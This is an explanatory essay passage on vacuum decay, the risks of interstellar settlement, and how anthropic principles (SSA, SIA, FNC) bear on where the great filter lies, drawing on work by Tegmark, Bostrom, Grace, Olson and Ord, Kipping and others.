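If a civilisation expands faster than these speeds and triggers are common, the bubbles destroy most of what it has settled, but some galaxies near the edge survive. If it expands more slowly, every settled galaxy is within reach of some possible trigger, and with enough triggers almost nothing survives. After many billions of years, the expansion of space will separate distant groups of galaxies completely, so a disaster in one will no longer reach the others. Only an expansion that began early and moved fast can get far enough to become impossible to end in this sense.

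### A disaster that removes its witnesses

The light from a vacuum bubble would arrive at almost the same moment as the bubble, so anyone who saw it would be about to die. Observers who are still alive therefore see a sky without bubbles, however common bubbles are. This weakens the argument that vacuum decay would already have happened if it were possible. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that even if a typical region of space were destroyed every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves in one that had survived so far.

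Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If bubbles destroyed regions of space at random, at an average interval τ, the chance that a region survived until a time t after the Big Bang would be e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be improbably late. They combined the survival formula with estimates of when habitable planets formed and ruled out intervals shorter than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and shorter than 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent. They also report a suggestion from the physicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé that would make the limit stricter, because the region from which a bubble could have reached us grows with time.

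Adrian Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected to the first version of this argument. If a disaster can strike a planet only after it has formed, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of lasting the next five billion years, so the Earth's formation date gives no evidence about how common such disasters are. Kent is right about asteroids, strange matter and hostile robots. Vacuum decay is the exception, because it would also destroy the gas that planets form from. The expanded version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay.

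The limit covers bubbles that start spontaneously or through natural events such as cosmic rays. It would not hold for bubbles made by civilisations, because such bubbles might have become possible only recently. A civilisation that made one might also be visible before it destroyed itself. If it spent a million years rebuilding its galaxy and then triggered the decay, everyone the bubble eventually reached would see the rebuilding for a million years before dying.

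### Do more settlements mean more danger?

People often recommend settling other planets as insurance. Stone accepts that it protects against asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war but argues that it makes the largest dangers worse. Each independent settlement is one more group that could trigger vacuum decay or release hostile probes, and only one has to do it. If each of n groups has a constant probability p of doing so per century, the chance that at least one does so within t centuries is

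1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

which approaches certainty as n and t grow. His sequel quotes Toby Ord on the same trade-off. With 100 billion settled systems, a civilisation goes through 100 billion centuries' worth of this kind of risk in every century.

To illustrate how the two effects combine, suppose that in each century every settled system has a 5 per cent chance of losing its population and a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. As long as one system survives, it can resettle the others.

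| Settled systems | Chance per century that all fail separately | Chance per century that one destroys all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 130 million |
| 1 million | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

With these numbers, the risk is lowest with seven systems, and much higher with a billion than with one. With 100 billion systems, each would need less than a 1 in 10¹³ chance of causing the disaster in a century to keep the total risk below 1 per cent over that time.

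Stone's conclusion depends on such disasters being possible. He originally put the chance that vacuum decay could happen at 50 per cent. The averages from his survey imply a figure closer to 9 per cent for decay that technology can trigger, which requires both a false vacuum and somebody able to upset it. He gives a 75 per cent chance that hostile self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilisation, but in the sequel he thinks they may be easy to defend against unless they have time to build up in empty space. His confidence that any disaster of this kind is possible now varies from 20 to 70 per cent "depending on the day". He also suspects that at least half of the possible dangers are still unknown, which makes the argument hard to refute or support.

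The risk per settlement could also fall over time. If the total risk across all settlements were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in each later one, the cumulative risk would never exceed 2 per cent. But because the number of settlements would be growing, the risk from each would have to fall even faster. Stone considers several ways this could happen. Machines could gather energy in most systems without any independent group living there. If causing vacuum decay required the resources of many stars, limits on ownership could stop anyone from gathering enough. He thinks the best reason for optimism is that advanced civilisations may come to agree about what matters, in which case hardly anyone would want to run the experiment. Such agreement would reduce the risk of malice more than the risk of accidents.

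A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* replied that backups spread over many systems would make any local damage temporary. Stone agreed but saw no defence against vacuum decay, which would destroy the backups too.

Whether such a disaster could act as the great filter depends on how far an expansion would get first. Suppose settlers would fill a galaxy of 100 billion systems in ten million years, with the number of settled systems growing as the cube of the time. At a risk of one in a billion per system per century, the disaster would typically strike after about 250,000 years, when they held one or two million systems, or about one in 60,000. Astronomers in other galaxies would probably never have noticed them.

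This would be a powerful late filter if the disaster stopped at the edge of the galaxy. But a shared flaw or a war would have to reach every one of those million systems and leave nothing that could spread. Vacuum decay would do that reliably, but it would not stop at the galaxy's edge. In Kipping's terms it is also an infection, and one infection per billion galaxies, spreading at nearly the speed of light, would have been enough to overrun half the universe by now. If vacuum decay regularly ended expansions, either expansions must begin almost as rarely as they would if nothing ended them, or we live in one of the few places that the bubbles of decay have not yet reached.

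## What our own existence says about where the filter lies

Even if settlers or bubbles of vacuum decay have overrun most of the universe, we would find ourselves in one of the remaining gaps, however rare they are. Many people conclude that our existence is no evidence about where the filter lies, while others think it is strong evidence that the filter lies ahead.

*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) notes that if life is common, our existence is unsurprising, but it is hard to explain why we see nobody else. Rare life would explain the empty sky but make our own existence surprising. The dispute is over whether that surprise is evidence against life being rare.

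### Two rules and two worlds

Suppose two worlds seem equally likely. In both, everyone at our stage sees an empty sky, and each planet has the same number of people while it is at our stage. In the early-filter world, only ten planets reach our stage, and one of their civilisations later expands, eventually adding as many people as live on 90 planets at our stage. In the late-filter world, 1,000 planets reach our stage, and all their civilisations die out soon afterwards.

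The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. To use it, we have to choose which observers to include (the reference class). If we include only people at our stage, we would find ourselves at this stage in either world, so we learn nothing. If we include everyone who ever lives, only 10 per cent of people in the early-filter world are at our stage, compared with all of them in the late-filter world, so the odds shift to ten to one in favour of the late filter.

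The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that our existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. The late-filter world has 100 times as many people in our position, so even odds become 100 to one in favour of a late filter.

The last column of the table shows a variant of the late-filter world in which the civilisations on its 1,000 planets survive but do not spread. For each person who lives at our stage, 99 live later.

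| Rule | Probability of the late filter if it kills everyone | Probability of the late filter if it keeps everyone at home |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting people at our stage | 50% | 50% |
| SSA, counting everyone who ever lives | 91% | 9% |
| SIA | 99% | 99% |

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) with the wide reference class makes any world with a large later population less likely, wherever those people live. It therefore makes extinction more likely, but not a late filter as such. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a late filter of either kind, because it depends only on how many planets get as far as ours.

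The wide version of SSA leads to the doomsday argument. About 50 billion people were born before us. If N people will ever live, a random draw has a 1/N chance of landing on our place in the order, so the argument favours a small N and an early end. SIA cancels this by favouring worlds with more people, which multiplies the odds by N. Hanson rejected the doomsday argument and adopted SIA.

### Grace's argument

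Grace (2010) showed in *SIA doomsday* that SIA leads to its own doomsday argument if there is a great filter. She drew three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another and before space colonisation in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the early-filter worlds, while all three do in the late-filter world. If the worlds start out equally likely, SIA gives the late-filter world a probability of three fifths.

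In *Very Bad News*, Hanson accepted the argument and wrote that he would "drastically increase" his estimate of "our existential risk". He also became keener on refuges.

*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* discusses why SIA avoids one doomsday argument but not the other. The ordinary argument compares worlds that differ in how many people live after us, and we already know that we are not among those people. In Grace's argument, the worlds differ in how many people live at our stage, and we could be any of them.

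With realistic numbers, the shift is enormous. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* quotes an example from Grace in which someone gives a one in a billion chance that half the filter lies ahead, and is otherwise sure that the part ahead is at most a factor of ten. If the whole filter is 21 powers of ten, planets reach our stage at least three billion times as often in the world where half the filter lies ahead. SIA multiplies the odds of that world by the same factor, so this person should now think it at least three times as likely as not.

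This reverses the result of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which found that the empty sky mostly lowers our estimate of how often life begins. Under SIA, worlds where life hardly ever begins lose almost all their probability because they contain so few people like us. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that SIA, which is disputed, would overturn their case for rare intelligence.

*SIA Won't Doom You* objects that the result depends on which possible worlds we start with, and that we should compare ourselves only with civilisations that reached our stage at about the same time. SIA would also favour a world with no filter where life everywhere took billions of years to get going, so the galaxy is now full of civilisations like ours that have not had time to travel. The theory that gamma-ray bursts held life back until recently describes such a world. Grace's conclusion therefore requires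 that civilisations like ours also arose long ago. That seems likely, since many planets are billions of years older than the Earth, but SIA does not establish it.

Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares SIA and SSA with full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), a rule that Radford Neal proposed. FNC asks how likely it is that someone, somewhere, has exactly our experiences. If each of N people has a tiny chance ε of having them, that probability is

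1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε

so FNC favours large populations at our stage almost exactly as SIA does. The approximation fails once N is so large that exact duplicates are likely. Xu points out that the rule undermines itself here, because it works only without duplicates but strongly favours worlds that are full of them.

Grace concludes that we should expect a higher risk of extinction as long as one of the three rules is right, though she acknowledges that SSA gives different results in some cases. According to *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, SSA affects only the filter steps between stages that the reference class at least partly covers. If the class covers only people at our stage, SSA gives no reason to expect a larger late filter, as in the first row of the table. The rules therefore agree only if one also accepts a wide reference class, and even then they agree about extinction,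 not about whether civilisations stay at home.

### What a search of distant galaxies could tell us

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, combined SIA with a model of civilisations that spread across the universe. Civilisations reach our stage at a rate γ, a fraction q of them go on to expand, and the expansions all move at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. The share of space that is still empty today is

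g = exp(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on when planets formed and how space has stretched. New civilisations arise only in empty space, so the number of observers in our position is proportional to γ × g. Olson and Ord count them per unit of volume, which avoids comparing infinite totals if the universe is infinite.

They assume that we know almost nothing about γ, so they give each power of ten the same prior probability. The total number of observers, summed over all values of γ, is then proportional to 1/(qv³). Under SIA, we therefore divide the prior probability of each value of q by q, and of each value of v by v³. A universe can hold more civilisations like ours today if few of them expand or if those that do are slow.

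If we started out thinking it equally likely that half of all civilisations expand or that only one in a thousand does, then after applying SIA we should favour the smaller figure by 500 to one. If we started out undecided between top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of the speed of light, we should end up 99.9 per cent sure of the slower one.

Olson and Ord also ask whether the reason so few civilisations expand could be harmless. They split q into the chance of surviving until expansion is possible and the chance of expanding after that. SIA makes us more pessimistic about both by the same rule, so it raises our estimate of the risk of extinction along with that of every other obstacle that all civilisations face.

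A search for expanding civilisations can undo the shift in our estimate of v. SIA favours slow expansions by assuming there are a great many of them, and slow expansions are visible long before they reach us. If a perfect search found none, our estimate would return to its value before we used SIA. If it found one, astronomers could work out v from its shape.

No search result changes the estimate of q. By searching the sky we can learn how many expansions there are, which depends on γ × q, but not whether few civilisations reach our stage or many do and nearly all fail. Under SIA, the second explanation is always more likely. Our estimate of q would rise again only if humanity succeeded in expanding, and Olson and Ord note that this would come too late to guide us.

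They suggest that we can test SIA, and with it their pessimism about survival, by seeing how fast spacecraft can go. Their example is Breakthrough Starshot, a project that aimed for a fifth of the speed of light. If much higher speeds proved practical, that would count against either SIA or their model of the universe.

This test is weaker than it looks, because astronomers have already searched a little. For a search that would reveal a share F of the expansions whose light has reached us, and that finds none, the divisor v³ becomes

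v³ + F(1 − v³)

If existing surveys would have revealed even a tenth of them, the odds in favour of the slower speed fall from 729 to one to about 7.5 to one, and if surveys would have revealed half, the odds fall below two to one. Olson and Ord do not settle how much current data would have shown, so fast spacecraft might be only mild evidence against SIA.

### Does a full universe limit the number of observers?

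Expansion destroys the places where new observers could arise, so SIA cannot favour an unlimited number of expanding civilisations. Kipping uses this to estimate how full the universe should be. In his model, each galaxy produces expansions at a rate λ and a share exp(−kλ) of galaxies is still untouched today, where k depends on the speed and starting date of the expansions. If observers like us arise at a rate proportional to λ, their number is proportional to

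λ × exp(−kλ)

The weight is largest when kλ = 1, where expansions have filled 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the universe. A rate ten times lower has about a quarter of the maximum weight, and a rate ten times higher has about 1/800.

The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the speed, starting date and present date are fixed, that λ varies across a range of possible universes, and that overrun regions produce nobody like us. The weight peaks at this figure, but it may not be the most probable value once we include our prior beliefs about λ. Kipping warns that a proper calculation counting moments of experience instead of observers would have to follow the universe into the far future. His rough calculation favours universes that produce many civilisations and then fill up quickly.

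The assumption that matters most for the filter is that observers arise in proportion to λ, which holds the fraction of civilisations that expand constant. If we let that fraction vary, as Olson and Ord do, the number of observers is proportional to

γ × exp(−kqγ)

For any given q, this still peaks when the universe is 63 per cent full, but the height of the peak is proportional to 1/q. A universe where one civilisation in a thousand expands can be as full as one where every civilisation does, and hold a thousand times as many civilisations like ours. So competition for space limits the number of expansions, but SIA still favours a late filter.

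Kipping also thinks SIA somewhat supports the idea that expansions occur. Without them, SIA would favour a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with the silence. He accepts that something else could be keeping the number of observers down. The conflict is also fairly weak, because radio searches have covered so little.

### The simulation reply

Xu, who based his post on interviews with Shulman, argues that SIA doesn't favour a late filter. Grace's argument assumes that people in our position live only on planets whose civilisations have not yet expanded. But a civilisation that has filled many galaxies might run computer simulations of people like us. Bostrom had argued that, unless nearly all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations or choose not to run them, we are almost certainly living in one.

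Someone who follows SIA should strongly favour the hypothesis that civilisations run simulations, because simulations could contain so many observers. Xu supposes that an expanding civilisation would create a trillion times as many simulated people in our apparent position, per galaxy, as would live on planets at our stage if the filter were late. SIA then favours expansion and simulation over a late filter by a trillion to one. Someone who gave simulated people only a one in a million chance of being conscious would still get odds of a million to one.

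Simulations are most numerous when expanding civilisations have taken nearly all the available resources. That requires about one such civilisation in each region that it could reach. Beyond that, the number of simulations depends little on how many civilisations reach our stage or what share of them expand, so SIA gives no strong reason to believe or doubt that the filter is late in the world outside the simulation.

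Suppose the civilisations that expand in the early-filter world simulate as many people in our position as live on a million planets. That world then has about 1,000,010 planets' worth of such people, against 1,000 in the late-filter world, so under SIA the early filter has a probability of 99.9 per cent. The wide version of SSA no longer favours the late filter either, because almost everyone in both worlds now seems to be at our stage.

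However, if we learned that we were not in a simulation, under SIA we would again compare ten planets with 1,000, and the probability of a late filter would return to 99 per cent. Xu's reply therefore removes the inference from SIA to a late filter, but Grace's argument still applies to anyone planning for an unsimulated future. The reply also assumes SIA only for the sake of argument, since Xu and Shulman do not endorse it.

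### Should we accept SIA?

The best-known objection to SIA is that it settles questions about physics without experiments. In a story that Xu retells, physicists have two equally plausible theories. One implies that the universe has a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. As they prepare an experiment to test them, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Grace uses the same reasoning to argue that the filter is ahead, without examining any specific danger.

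Rejecting SIA causes problems too. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every other view has to accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, are willing to accept it. They start from the FNC rule, which they think leads to absurd confidence. Someone who had spent her whole life in a jail cell might begin by treating every power of ten for the chance that life begins on a suitable planet as equally likely. Under the rule, she could then be 99.9 per cent sure, from her existence alone, that this chance is more than one in a thousand.

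Brewer and colleagues therefore add a sampling step. If there are M observers, the chance that one of them has exactly your memories is about Mε. The chance that a random draw picks that one is 1/M. The product is ε, whatever M is, as long as there is at least one observer. If the universe has N suitable sites and observers arise at each with probability p, our existence supports each value of p in proportion to

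1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N planets independently has probability p of producing observers, the chance that at least one does is close to one whenever p is much larger than 1/N. Our existence therefore shows only that observers are probably not so rare that the universe would have none.

On this rule, our existence doesn't favour either world, since both contain observers. Adding the fact that we live at our stage and not later gives the same answer as the wide version of SSA, a 91 per cent probability of a late filter that kills everyone. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class limited to people at our stage would be too small for asking how many people live later, so on their view the 50 per cent in the first row of the table is a mistake.

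### What depends on the rule

The choice of anthropic rule can affect the answer more than the astronomy does. In Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which starts from a middle-of-the-road prior and an empty sky, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is less than 0.1 per cent under the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the same inputs give 85 per cent if the reference class excludes members of expanding civilisations and 89 per cent if it includes them. Even SSA would favour the existence of other expanding civilisations if we were certain that planets of long-lived stars could support advanced life.

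Under SIA, some civilisations can still expand. In the world that best fits Cook's data, about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours expand, and they already hold 22 per cent of the observable universe. But he assumed from the start that at least 1 per cent expand, so his model excluded the much stronger late filters that worry Grace.

Under every rule, we can dismiss worlds so hostile to life that nobody would be in them. The trade-off between early and late filters also holds under every rule, but learning that the past steps were easy would change our minds more under some rules than others. Finding life on Mars would shock someone who thinks we are probably alone, but a follower of SIA who ignores simulations already believes that life begins easily. None of the rules makes a machine civilisation that spreads visibly a better explanation of the empty sky.

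Our estimate of how large the late filter is, and whether it is deadly, depends on which anthropic rule we use, who counts as an observer and whether simulated people are included. Xu and Shulman prefer to avoid the question by using anthropic decision theory, which Armstrong developed. Under this theory, we work out what everyone in our position should do, without changing the probabilities. Cook applies it to someone who wants the future to contain as much good as possible. He weights each possible world by how many civilisations in our position go on to expand and how much space each would control.

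For such a person, the late filter largely loses its special importance. If only one civilisation in a thousand succeeds in expanding, instead of all of them, a given number of expansions requires a thousand times as many civilisations to face our decision, but each has a thousandth of the chance of shaping the future. These factors cancel, so how much effort to put into preventing wars or engineered diseases depends on ordinary evidence about those dangers.
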